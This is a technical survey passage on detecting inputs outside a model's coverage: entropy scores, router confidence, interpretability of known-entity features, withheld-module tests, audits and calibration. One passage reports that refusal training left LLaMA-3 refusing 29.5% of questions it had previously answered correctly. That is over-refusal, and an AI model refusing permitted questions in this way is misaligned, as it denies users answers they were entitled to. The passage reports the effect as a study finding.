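Li and colleagues also tried to measure the error that no detector could remove. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an Oracle, to separate the final-layer features of ImageNet images from those of one unfamiliar collection, and tested it on held-out images from both. They counted any shortfall from a perfect AUROC as irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was above 5% even for the largest DINOv2 model.

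Ordinary detectors did considerably worse than the Oracle. Li and colleagues attribute much of this gap to features that don't help recognize a given collection. When they kept only the components that worked best for each collection, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

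Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of such an advantage carries over to a new source of images. They fitted detectors to unfamiliar images and tested them either on other images from the same collection or on a collection left out of the fitting. The reference score, VarRatio, needs no unfamiliar data and compares the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes. The table gives average AUROCs for 11 ImageNet models and six CIFAR-100 network designs.

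| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Weights for all final-layer features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The linear classifier in the last row is close to Li and colleagues' Oracle. On ImageNet, it loses about three quarters of its advantage over VarRatio when the unfamiliar images come from a new collection. On CIFAR-100, it does worse than a score that requires no fitting. The classifier had mostly learned to recognize particular collections, so much of the gap that Li and colleagues consider reducible would remain for a detector built without knowing which unfamiliar inputs it will receive. This supports their wider argument but makes the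 Oracle a poor estimate of what a practical detector could achieve.

Balachandran discusses Li and colleagues' paper and mostly agrees with it. In 19 tests without leaked classes, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar class separated it from familiar data with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched that performance. Lee and Kang's finding limits this evidence too, because the classifier was tested on the same unfamiliar class it was trained on.

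The word "irreducible" is nonetheless too strong, because the estimate applies only to linear classifiers that use the final layer of a fixed network. A non-linear classifier changes little. In Lee and Kang's ImageNet test on the same collections, a small neural network reached 0.991 and the linear fit reached 0.989. Earlier layers can add more. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) combined several layers in *Prototype Fusion* and reported AUROC gains of up to 4.41%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that adding intermediate layers helped on every collection it tested.

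The benefit of using earlier layers depends on what makes the input unfamiliar. In the sparse-autoencoder study, earlier layers were best for textures and corrupted images, while the final layer was best for NINCO. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that using a single intermediate layer brought marginal and inconsistent gains over the final one. Earlier layers therefore seem least useful for new objects that closely resemble familiar ones, which are also the cases the final layer handles worst.

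Changing the training also reduces the error. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) trained classifiers for a single domain with guidance from a teacher network. For inputs from outside the domain, this lowered the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 25.55% to 13.94% on one network design, but only from 22.30% to 21.46% on another. The teacher alone missed 1.09% of inputs from other domains, but 81.21% of those from new classes within the same domain.

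The strongest evidence that the limit belongs to the classifier rather than the task comes from vision-language models, which compare an image with written labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave such models extra "negative" labels for things outside ImageNet:

familiarity = similarity to ImageNet labels / (similarity to ImageNet labels + similarity to negative labels)

The best model accepted 71.8% of the 655 difficult images without negative labels, but only 6.0% when the negative labels were the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the collection. Its image features clearly contain the distinction, but this version of the test requires someone to have already named the unfamiliar objects. When the researchers instead asked a language model to list 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class in advance, the figure was 51.3%. This method can help considerably if a builder can predict the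 likely confusions, particularly in a narrow field where the list of relatives is short.

### Token probability and agreement in language models

A language model can express almost any answer, so it isn't forced to label an airplane as a cat, as a classifier with no airplane category might be. But its probabilities measure how likely the next token is, not whether the answer is true. Each wording of a correct answer may get a low probability because the probability is divided between two phrasings, and a common misconception may get a high one.

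The score that takes the least computation is the average entropy of the token probabilities. Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, compute it from the few most likely tokens that commercial services report. This loses very little information. For Mistral-Small, the ten most likely tokens typically covered more than 99.99% of the probability. The researchers also train a version that weights the tokens by rank and accounts for brief peaks in entropy, since a single uncertain name or date may reveal a false answer. They warn that entropy can miss false answers the model gives with high certainty.

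Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, build peaks into a fixed formula. They collect token entropies from answers known to be sound and compute F(h), the share of those entropies at or below h. The score for a new answer is:

score = √(F(average entropy) × F(highest entropy))

If the average is at the 80th percentile of the reference entropies and the highest is at the 99th, the score is 0.89. Villani and colleagues tested this score on eight question sets and ten models, including GPT-4.1, with 500 answers for each combination. It did better than the other methods that need only one answer and its token probabilities. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that generate several answers and use far more computation.

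Villani and colleagues also prove that the error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer, but the guarantee has limited practical value. It assumes that token entropies are independent and that false answers have a higher average entropy than correct ones. A confident false answer breaks the second assumption. The bound is also weak for ordinary answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens and a threshold half a nat above the normal average, it guarantees only a false alarm rate below 70%. Computing entropy over only the 20 most likely tokens tightens the bound to 0.4%, if the independence assumption holds.

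Agreement-based methods sample several answers to the same question and compare them. One such method, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy across the groups, so differences in wording don't count as uncertainty. If five samples give five different dates for a battle, the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. If all five give the same date, the entropy is zero even if the date is wrong, so sampling can detect guesses that vary but not a mistake the model makes every time.

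Villani and colleagues used eight question sets, including trivia, school mathematics and reading comprehension. Their results show that token entropy can predict errors on familiar kinds of question, and that asking the same question several times may add little there. They don't show that the score from either method rises when the subject is new. BART's results on QNLI are a reason not to assume that it does, as is the finding by Fonseca and colleagues that next-token entropy tended to be lower when the model was wrong on questions about common misconceptions. An operator who expects new subjects should test the score on questions about them, such as questions about events after the model's training ended.

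### Stated confidence and abstention

A model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage, which is convenient when a service hides the token probabilities. But the statement is itself generated text, and a model may write "90% sure" regardless of how likely it is to be right. Operators should check the calibration of these statements separately on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. If a model is right on 90% of familiar questions and 50% of unfamiliar ones, but states 90% confidence for all of them, its statements look well calibrated on the familiar questions but don't help distinguish them from the unfamiliar ones.

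Abstention tests check whether a model refuses to answer questions that have no valid answer, such as those that rest on a false premise or omit a necessary fact. The refusal rate on such questions means little by itself, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, and a model refuses 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It refuses 170 questions, but only 80 of them (47%) are unanswerable.

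Unanswerable questions differ from unfamiliar ones. A school arithmetic problem with a missing number has no answer, even though the type of problem is familiar. A question about an obscure company may have a clear answer that the model never learned. A model could therefore learn to detect missing numbers and false premises without getting any better at detecting questions it hasn't learned to answer.

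Moslonka and colleagues came closer to testing a coverage gap. They wrote 50 questions about an 81-page company report and had the model answer them with and without the relevant pages. Because the questions stay the same, a change in entropy can't come from a change of subject, as it can when a test compares two question sets. They report that their method also worked on this kind of financial document. But with only 50 answers of each kind, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09, and we can't tell from one report how the score would behave on others.

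## Finding novel inputs that are handled confidently and wrongly

A confident failure is an input that the system handles wrongly while the score in use looks normal. A threshold can't catch it, because the threshold has to accept scores in that range. Builders therefore have to search for such failures. At least four mechanisms can cause them, and a signal that reveals one may miss another.

### Confidence far from the training data

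A linear router becomes more certain as its input grows, even if nothing else about the input changes. Multiplying the hidden state u by a factor c multiplies every routing logit by c, so the ratio of two gate weights becomes:

gᵢ / gⱼ = exp(c · (lᵢ − lⱼ))

| Scale of the input | Logits | Top gate weight | Routing entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.43 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.61 | 1.05 |
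| 10 | 10, 5, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The top module may suit the enlarged input no better than it suits the original, yet a detector based on gate weights would rank the enlarged input as the least suspicious of the three. Adding a reject option with its logit fixed at 0 doesn't help here, because its weight falls from 0.14 to less than 0.0001.

Much the same happens in whole networks, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the class logits are a linear function of the input:

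f(x) = Vx + a

As an input x is multiplied by a larger and larger factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From there on, the logits are αVx + a, and the gaps between them grow linearly with α, so the softmax probability of the leading class approaches 1. This holds for almost every x, provided that V has no two identical rows in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

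Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only means that the effect appears at a larger α. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. That seems too strong if the output includes the raw logits, which usually leave their normal range as α grows. A detector that flags both unusually large and unusually small logits would catch many inputs that are far enough from the training data.

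Radial basis function networks don't have this problem. Their logits are weighted sums of terms exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), one for each training example xₗ. These terms all approach zero far from the data, so with K classes, every probability approaches 1/K. The Gaussian gate described earlier also computes distances, but its logits have no exponential and are in effect linear in h, so it becomes more certain far from the data, just as a linear router does.

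The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Normalizing the router's input similarly limits its size. Many language models divide the hidden state by its typical size just before the MoE layer, so making the hidden state ten times as large doesn't change the router's logits. This prevents the router from becoming confident because of the hidden state's length alone, but it can still be confident because of the direction.

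A small component of the hidden state can be enough to make the router confident. A normalized state of 2,048 numbers, each of typical size one, has a length of about 45. If the routing vectors of modules A and B differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits is 45 times the cosine of the angle between that difference vector and the hidden state. A cosine of 0.1 gives a gap of 4.5, so A gets about 90 times the weight of B. At that cosine, only 1% of the hidden state's squared length lies along the difference vector, and the other 99% could be unlike anything in the training data.

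Normalization also discards the vector's length, so a builder may want to record it first. In language models, the warning sign could be a short vector rather than a long one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured the hidden states of the subjects of factual questions. When LLaMA-3-8B gave a wrong answer that depended little on the subject, these states were about 5% shorter in the middle layers than for correct answers. Longer vectors are therefore unlikely to explain confident errors about obscure people.

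### Familiar features without the knowledge behind them

A novel input can have the features that select a module even when that module hasn't learned to answer it correctly. Suppose a user asks for the right dose of ibuprofen for a 30-kilogram dog. The drug, the dose and the body weight all point to a module for human medicine, which may get nearly all of the gate weight. That module learned about human patients, and a dose that is safe for a person can poison a dog. This is a routing error if the system also has a veterinary module, and a coverage gap if no module can answer the question. The gate weight may be equally high in both cases.

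Router training does little to prevent this. A router needs only a few cues to separate human medicine from law or cooking, and if every patient in its training data was human, learning to detect whether a patient is human would not have helped it route those examples.

Zheng and colleagues hypothesize, but have not measured, that text estimated from an image is misrouted, which would be a similar fault. Their remedy starts from the average of randomly chosen texts in the training data and adds details from the data available for the current case. The estimate should then reach a text expert, but part of its content still comes from other cases. Normal routing would show that the estimate resembles text, but it could still lack the facts the prediction needs.

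The router can also pick the best available module, which then extrapolates badly. A module trained on tax rules up to 2024 is the right choice for a question about the rules for 2026, but it may give the old rates with high confidence. No routing score can expose this error, because a perfect router would have made the same choice. The warning has to come from the module, for instance from the distance between the input and the module's training examples. Even that may fail for the tax question, because it looks almost exactly like questions from earlier years. A simple rule that compares the date in the question with the date of the training data would work better.

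### Distinctions that training removes

Training favors features that help with familiar inputs and can discard features that only novel inputs would need. Part of this loss happens at the router. The gate weights of a linear router with N experts depend only on the N − 1 independent differences between logits. A router with 128 experts therefore responds to at most 127 directions in a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. Changes in the remaining 1,921 directions don't affect the gate weights.

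If the hidden state still contains the distinction, a detector that reads the hidden state can find it even though the router doesn't use it. If earlier layers have removed it, as in the network that gave dogs almost the same features as cats, no score computed from the hidden state or later layers can recover it. A builder can tell these cases apart by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states of successive layers. If probes separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs in layer 10 but not in layer 20, the detector should read layer 10. The probe needs testing on unfamiliar inputs from a new source, since it may only have learned to recognize one dataset.

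Tools that simplify a hidden state can lose information too. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a long learned list, to make it easier to interpret. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares the original hidden states with such features on Imagenette, a small set of photographs. A linear classifier on the original states reached an F1 score of about 0.998, while the best combinations of features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder reached 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison is not quite fair because the linear classifier had more help from labels, but a detector built only on the simplified features could miss distinctions that are still present in the original states.

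### Features for known and unknown names

The most detailed evidence on how such failures happen comes from language models, because researchers have traced some of the computation that determines whether a model answers or refuses. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and left out the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on one group but not the other.

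The best features worked for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers. The unknown-name feature was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Strengthening it made the smaller model's chat version refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The feature seems to work by reducing attention to the name in later parts of the network, and that attention carries facts about the name to the answer.

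These interventions were large, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. Their effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions show that the feature can influence a refusal, but not how much it usually does.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress them, and the model answers. The unknown name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate the known-answer features, so the model declines to say which sport Batkin plays. When the researchers activated those features artificially, the model replied that he plays chess.

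The same suppression can happen without any intervention when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. The full paper, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces one such error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. For the less famous researcher Josh Batson, these features were inactive, and the model responded that it could not confidently name a paper.

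This closely resembles the ibuprofen example, since a recognizable feature leads the model to answer although it lacks the relevant knowledge. However, this is a single error, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the unknown-name features was also not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

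### Recognizing a name and getting the facts right

Later tests confirm that models carry a strong signal for familiar names, but they also show how little it reveals about the answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish language models on 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. The score measures how widely activity spreads over the neurons of one layer at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Activity aᵢ gives each neuron a share pᵢ, and the entropy of the shares is high when many neurons contribute:

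pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ², entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The table gives the AUROC for separating famous from invented names with this entropy or a close variant, whichever did better. It also gives the number of famous athletes that each model described correctly in all five sampled answers.

| Model size (parameters) | AUROC, famous or invented | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
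| 1.5 billion | 0.946 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.957 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.972 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separated the names almost as well as the largest but reliably described hardly any of the athletes. Strict grading somewhat exaggerates this failure, because it could mark an answer wrong when a length limit had cut it off. The signal separated famous from obscure real athletes with an AUROC of at least 0.971, so it is not just a reaction to odd spelling. It also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, so something about the invented names contributed.

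Among the famous athletes, the same score did not predict well which answers were right. For the largest model, it reached 0.681 under lenient grading, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the first answer token. A probe reached 0.929, but Brzezinka treats this as suggestive because the incorrect group had only nine athletes. The models also made almost no use of the signal, refusing twice and hedging once in 2,520 answers about all three groups of athletes.

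*Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts a model's hidden state for one prompt from its hidden state for another and translates the difference into words. The result included "alternating current" for the inventor Tesla, but little more than fragments of the names for invented inventors. Next-token entropy was 1.5 to 2.5 for the real inventors and 3.4 to 6.3 for the invented ones, so it separated these pairs. According to the paper, though, entropy still can't distinguish confident recall from confident hallucination.

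Cheang and colleagues raise the main objection to using internal signals to detect errors. They argue that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is drawing on something it learned about the subject, not whether the answer is true. A model that has often read about Barack Obama and Chicago together may use that association both to say correctly that he studied there and to say wrongly that he was born there.

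To test this, they blocked the flow of attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated with the subject if it changed more than the average correct answer did, and as unassociated otherwise. The table shows how well five scores separated each kind of error from correct answers.

| Score | LLaMA-3: associated | LLaMA-3: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
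|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

Answer probability was useless for detecting associated errors but good for detecting the rest. Ferrando and colleagues had found a feature that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, but they did not separate the two kinds of error, so their feature may also detect one kind much better than the other. Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how strongly they depended on the subject, so hidden states that reflect this dependence were bound to differ between the two groups. The most important finding for a monitor is that associated errors had the same answer probabilities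 as correct answers, which does not follow from how the errors were sorted.

Associated errors are also more common on popular subjects, where users are least likely to expect mistakes. On questions about the most popular subjects, LLaMA-3 was right 52% of the time, and 14% of its answers were associated errors, which made up about three in ten of its errors. On the least popular subjects, only 1% of its answers were associated errors. A detector tested on obscure names would therefore look much better than it is on popular subjects.

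Refusal training had the same problem. After being trained to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, LLaMA-3 refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly.

A model can even have a usable warning signal and still answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the first word of the response, they computed:

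margin = highest logit of any token that begins an answer − highest logit of any token that begins a refusal

The margin separated the two kinds of question with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the network that promote answering acted in earlier layers, while parts that promote refusing acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the later parts, even by a factor of 1,000, left the number of unsupported answers largely unchanged. A small classifier that used the activity of all these parts was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin. A separate monitor can therefore detect some unanswerable questions that the model's output does not flag. However, unanswerable questions differ from unfamiliar ones, and such a monitor could not detect an unfamiliar input if its distinguishing features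 had disappeared from the network's activity.

### The withheld-module test

A builder can create a realistic coverage gap before deployment by removing one module and its training data. This withheld-module test measures how often inputs from the missing domain still get normal scores.

1. Choose a domain that has its own module. Remove the module, and remove the domain's examples from the training data of the router, the other modules and any layers they share.
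2. Retrain the router on the remaining domains, along with any other part that learned from the removed examples.
3. Set the detector's threshold again on fresh familiar inputs, for instance so that it accepts 95% of them. The old threshold no longer applies, because the number of modules affects the normal range of scores.
4. Run test inputs from the withheld domain through the system, record their scores and grade the answers.
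5. Restore the domain and repeat the test with another one.

Suppose a withheld domain has 500 test inputs with these results:

| | Acceptable answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score | 120 | 180 |
| Flagged | 30 | 170 |

The system accepts 60% of the inputs as familiar, and 36% of all inputs are confident failures, meaning it accepts them but answers wrongly. The detector catches 170 of the 350 wrong answers. Running the other remaining modules on the 180 confident failures shows which are routing errors and which lie in a coverage gap. Running the withheld module on them shows which it could have answered, and so how many failed because that module was missing rather than because the question was difficult.

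The test is harder and more useful when the withheld domain closely resembles one that stays in training. If cardiology is withheld but general medicine stays, heart questions still share most of their features with a domain the router has seen. Artificial inputs such as random noise are not a substitute for a withheld domain. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* cautions that artificial negatives and real withheld classes test different aspects of generalization. It also notes that a low rate of false detections on unseen inputs can coincide with much worse performance on familiar ones, so the retrained system should also be tested on its remaining domains.

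The builder should report results for each domain, since an average can hide a domain whose inputs go almost entirely undetected. With 500 inputs, the 36% in the example has a margin of error of about four percentage points. But a builder who has withheld eight domains has only eight examples of what a new domain can look like, however many inputs each contains.

### Why deleting a module is a weaker test

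A quicker version deletes a module from a trained router and changes nothing else. However, the router has already been trained on the domain that should be new to it. It learned to score the other modules below the correct one on these inputs, and deleting the correct module doesn't undo that training.

Suppose an input has a logit of 5 for its own module and 0 for each of three others. If that module is deleted, the three remaining modules get equal weights, the entropy reaches its maximum and the detector flags the input. But a router that never saw the domain might give the three modules logits of 3, 0 and 0. The top weight would then be 0.91, and the detector would treat the input as normal. Sigmoid gates can make the deletion test even easier for the detector, because training may have pushed every other gate towards zero on these inputs.

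The rest of the system also keeps traces of the deleted module's domain. Shared layers retain features that distinguish the domain, which makes detection easier, and other modules may have learned from some of its examples, which improves their answers. Deletion can also make detection harder, since a closely related module may already have had a high logit and will dominate once the deleted module is gone. A detector that fails the deletion test probably needs work, but passing is only weak evidence that it will detect novel inputs.

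Deletion can be enough when the parts of a system learn separately. In Aljundi's Expert Gate, removing the last task's autoencoder and expert returns the system to its state before that task was added. If an earlier task is removed, later experts may still hold knowledge inherited from its expert.

Pretraining limits even the full test, because removing a subject completely from a large language model would require retraining it. A test with adapters therefore covers the router and the adapters but not the model underneath. Testing with material that appeared after the model's training ended can partly make up for this. Ferrando and colleagues used 283 song titles released after their models' training data ended, and found that the unknown-name features were active more often on them and the known-name features less often. In a large MoE model, there may be no module to withhold, because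 the experts need not correspond to subjects. A builder can instead withhold all the data on one subject while training a smaller copy, although the result may not carry over to the full model.

### Random audits of unflagged inputs

The withheld-module test finds only the kinds of gap that someone thought to create. To find others, a builder can draw inputs at random from those the detector did not flag and have people check the answers. If a share p of all unflagged inputs are failures, the chance of finding none among n random ones is:

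(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 0.99%, the chance of finding no failures in 300 audited cases is 5%. Finding none therefore bounds the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. For n audited cases with no failures, the bound is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits without a failure. One failure among 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

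Even if the bound is as low as 1%, a service that passes 100,000 unflagged answers a day could have 1,000 failures a day. The bound is also on the average over all traffic, so a rare kind of input can fail much more often. If 0.2% of unflagged inputs come from a domain where the system always fails, 300 random audits have a 55% chance of including none of them. The bound applies only to the period the sample came from, so the audit has to be repeated when users, modules or subjects change.

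The calculation assumes that the auditors recognize every failure. Confident failures are often plausible, so an auditor who judges an answer by how it reads will miss some. If auditors detect only 80% of failures, finding none in 300 cases bounds the true rate at about 1.2%, not 1%. Auditors should check each answer against an outside source, without seeing the system's confidence. The cases should also be independent, because 300 questions from a few users contain less information than 300 from different users.

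Sampling some groups more heavily, such as inputs sent to rarely used modules and questions about recent events, helps to find rare failures. The results of Cheang and colleagues are a reason to include questions about famous subjects as well. The overall estimate then has to weight each group by its share of the traffic. Suppose a rarely used module handles 5% of unflagged inputs, and an audit finds 12 failures in 300 of its inputs and none in 300 of the others. The estimated failure rate is 4% for that module but only 0.2% overall. A random sample of 600 would have included about 30 inputs from the module and probably one or two failures, too few to show where the problem is.

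Once audits have found a set of failures, the builder still has to find out what they have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are well suited to finding concepts that nobody specified in advance, although they are often worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts already named. Comparing the autoencoder features active in failures with those active in correctly handled inputs could suggest a kind of input to audit next, or a domain to withhold in the next test.

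## Setting a threshold and calibrating it

Using a score to flag inputs requires choosing a threshold. Calibration can mean adjusting the model's confidence to match how often it is right, which requires labelled examples of both right and wrong answers. It can also mean setting the false-alarm rate by finding the threshold that flags a chosen share of covered inputs, such as 5%, which requires only the scores of covered inputs.

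### Temperature scaling

The usual way to calibrate probabilities is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one positive number, T, before the softmax. A T above 1 evens out the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a 1958 test of calibration by Cox. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularized it for neural networks and found that this simple method was often the most effective.

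To fit T, a builder runs the model on labelled examples kept out of training and picks the value that minimizes the average of −ln(probability of the correct label). Mattei and Loureiro show that T has exactly one best value if the model gets at least one example wrong. If it gets them all right, which can easily happen with a small sample, lowering T always reduces this average, and the fitted model ends up giving its top label a probability near 1 on every input. Forbidding values below 1 prevents this.

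With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits:

confidence = σ(|l₁ − l₂| / T)

A larger gap between the two logits gives a higher confidence at any temperature T. Setting T to 2 turns confidences of 0.98 and 0.90 into 0.875 and 0.75, but the first input still ranks above the second. The AUROC therefore stays the same, and a threshold can split the inputs in the same ways as before, using different cutoffs. If covered and uncovered inputs had similar confidences before scaling, a threshold still can't separate them well afterwards.

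With three or more classes, temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes within each input but can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. At T = 1, logits of 2, 0 and −20 give a confidence of 0.88, and logits of 3, 0 and 0 give 0.91. At T = 2, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.69. Temperature scaling can therefore change the AUROC slightly, but fitting the temperature for calibration doesn't ensure that the AUROC improves.

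A fitted temperature also depends on the data used to fit it. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) tuned the temperature for a question-answering model on a set where 90% of the answers were correct, then applied it to a set where 10% were. The low temperature that suited the first set did not suit the second. The contrast is artificially large, but unfamiliar inputs also lower accuracy.

A temperature can also be applied to the router, but this can reduce accuracy. Li and Wicker applied one global temperature to the routing logits and sampled experts from the resulting weights. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. On Granite, the temperature reduced ECE from 0.252 to 0.107, while their variational router reached 0.015. The temperature also reduced accuracy from 74.6% to 71.6%.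 Scaling the output logits can't reduce accuracy, because it never changes which answer ranks first.

### Conformal p-values

To control false alarms, a builder can compare each new score with the scores of n held-out inputs, called the calibration set. The result is a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as suspicious) / (n + 1)

If 12 of 999 calibration scores are at least as suspicious as the new input's score, p is 13/1000, or 0.013. A detector that flags every input with p ≤ 0.05 would flag this input.

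If the new input comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing among the 50 most suspicious. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) sets out this guarantee, which holds for any score and any model.

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any score, so it doesn't limit misses. Random scores would satisfy it while flagging only 5% of uncovered inputs, the same rate as for covered ones. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues note in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without some prior information about the unfamiliar inputs. Converting scores to p-values also keeps their order, apart from ties, so it can't improve a weak detector.

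*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 2 to separate 38 kinds of banking request that a service supports from 39 that it does not. The highest softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.468 and the energy score 0.418, both worse than guessing. A conformal threshold on either score would still keep false alarms near the chosen rate, but it would let most unsupported requests through. A linear classifier on a hidden layer reached an AUROC of 0.958, but it was trained on examples of unsupported requests, apparently of the same 39 kinds as in the test.

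The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets a builder might have drawn. Bates and colleagues show that the true false-alarm rate varies between sets according to a Beta distribution. With 999 calibration inputs, the rate is between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of sets. With 100 inputs, the range is 1.6% to 9.9%. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, tested this by splitting 530,000 pictures of house numbers into 53 calibration sets, and the false-alarm rates varied almost exactly as predicted.

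A builder who needs more certainty about the false-alarm rate can use a stricter cutoff. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for the cutoff that keeps this rate below a target with a chosen probability. With 999 calibration inputs, flagging only inputs with p-values up to 0.041 gives 90% confidence that the rate stays below 5%.

The calibration set also determines what counts as a false alarm. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) uses only prompts that the model answered without hallucinating, so its guarantee limits how many of those answers the detector flags. To detect coverage gaps, the set should contain only covered inputs. A random sample of familiar inputs may include many uncovered ones, and if those have suspicious scores, they raise the threshold and the detector misses more gaps.

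### A deployment with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a service receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are uncovered, and its detector catches 80% of the uncovered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector correctly flags 80 inputs, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 covered ones, so only about 14% of its 575 flags are correct.

The routing scores in the language-model tests were much weaker, often with an AUROC of around 0.65. If the scores of covered and uncovered inputs follow normal distributions with equal variance, that AUROC means their averages are 0.54 standard deviations apart. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector then catches about 14 of the 100 uncovered inputs, and under 3% of the inputs it flags are uncovered. Under the same assumption, the stronger detector has an AUROC of 0.96.

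| False-alarm rate | False alarms | AUROC 0.96: caught | AUROC 0.96: flags that are right | AUROC 0.65: caught | AUROC 0.65: flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 80 | 14% | 14 | 2.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 56 | 36% | 4 | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 27 | 73% | Less than 1 | 5.2% |

With a stricter threshold, the strong detector produces a usable list of flags but misses most of the uncovered inputs, while the weak detector hardly improves. Very strict thresholds also need a large calibration set. With 999 calibration inputs, a 0.1% threshold flags only inputs with scores more suspicious than all 999, and the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.37%.

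A p-value is not the probability that an input is covered, because that probability also depends on how well the score separates covered from uncovered inputs and how common uncovered inputs are. By the same arithmetic, an input with a p-value of 0.013 has about a 10% chance of being uncovered with the strong detector and about 3% with the weak one.

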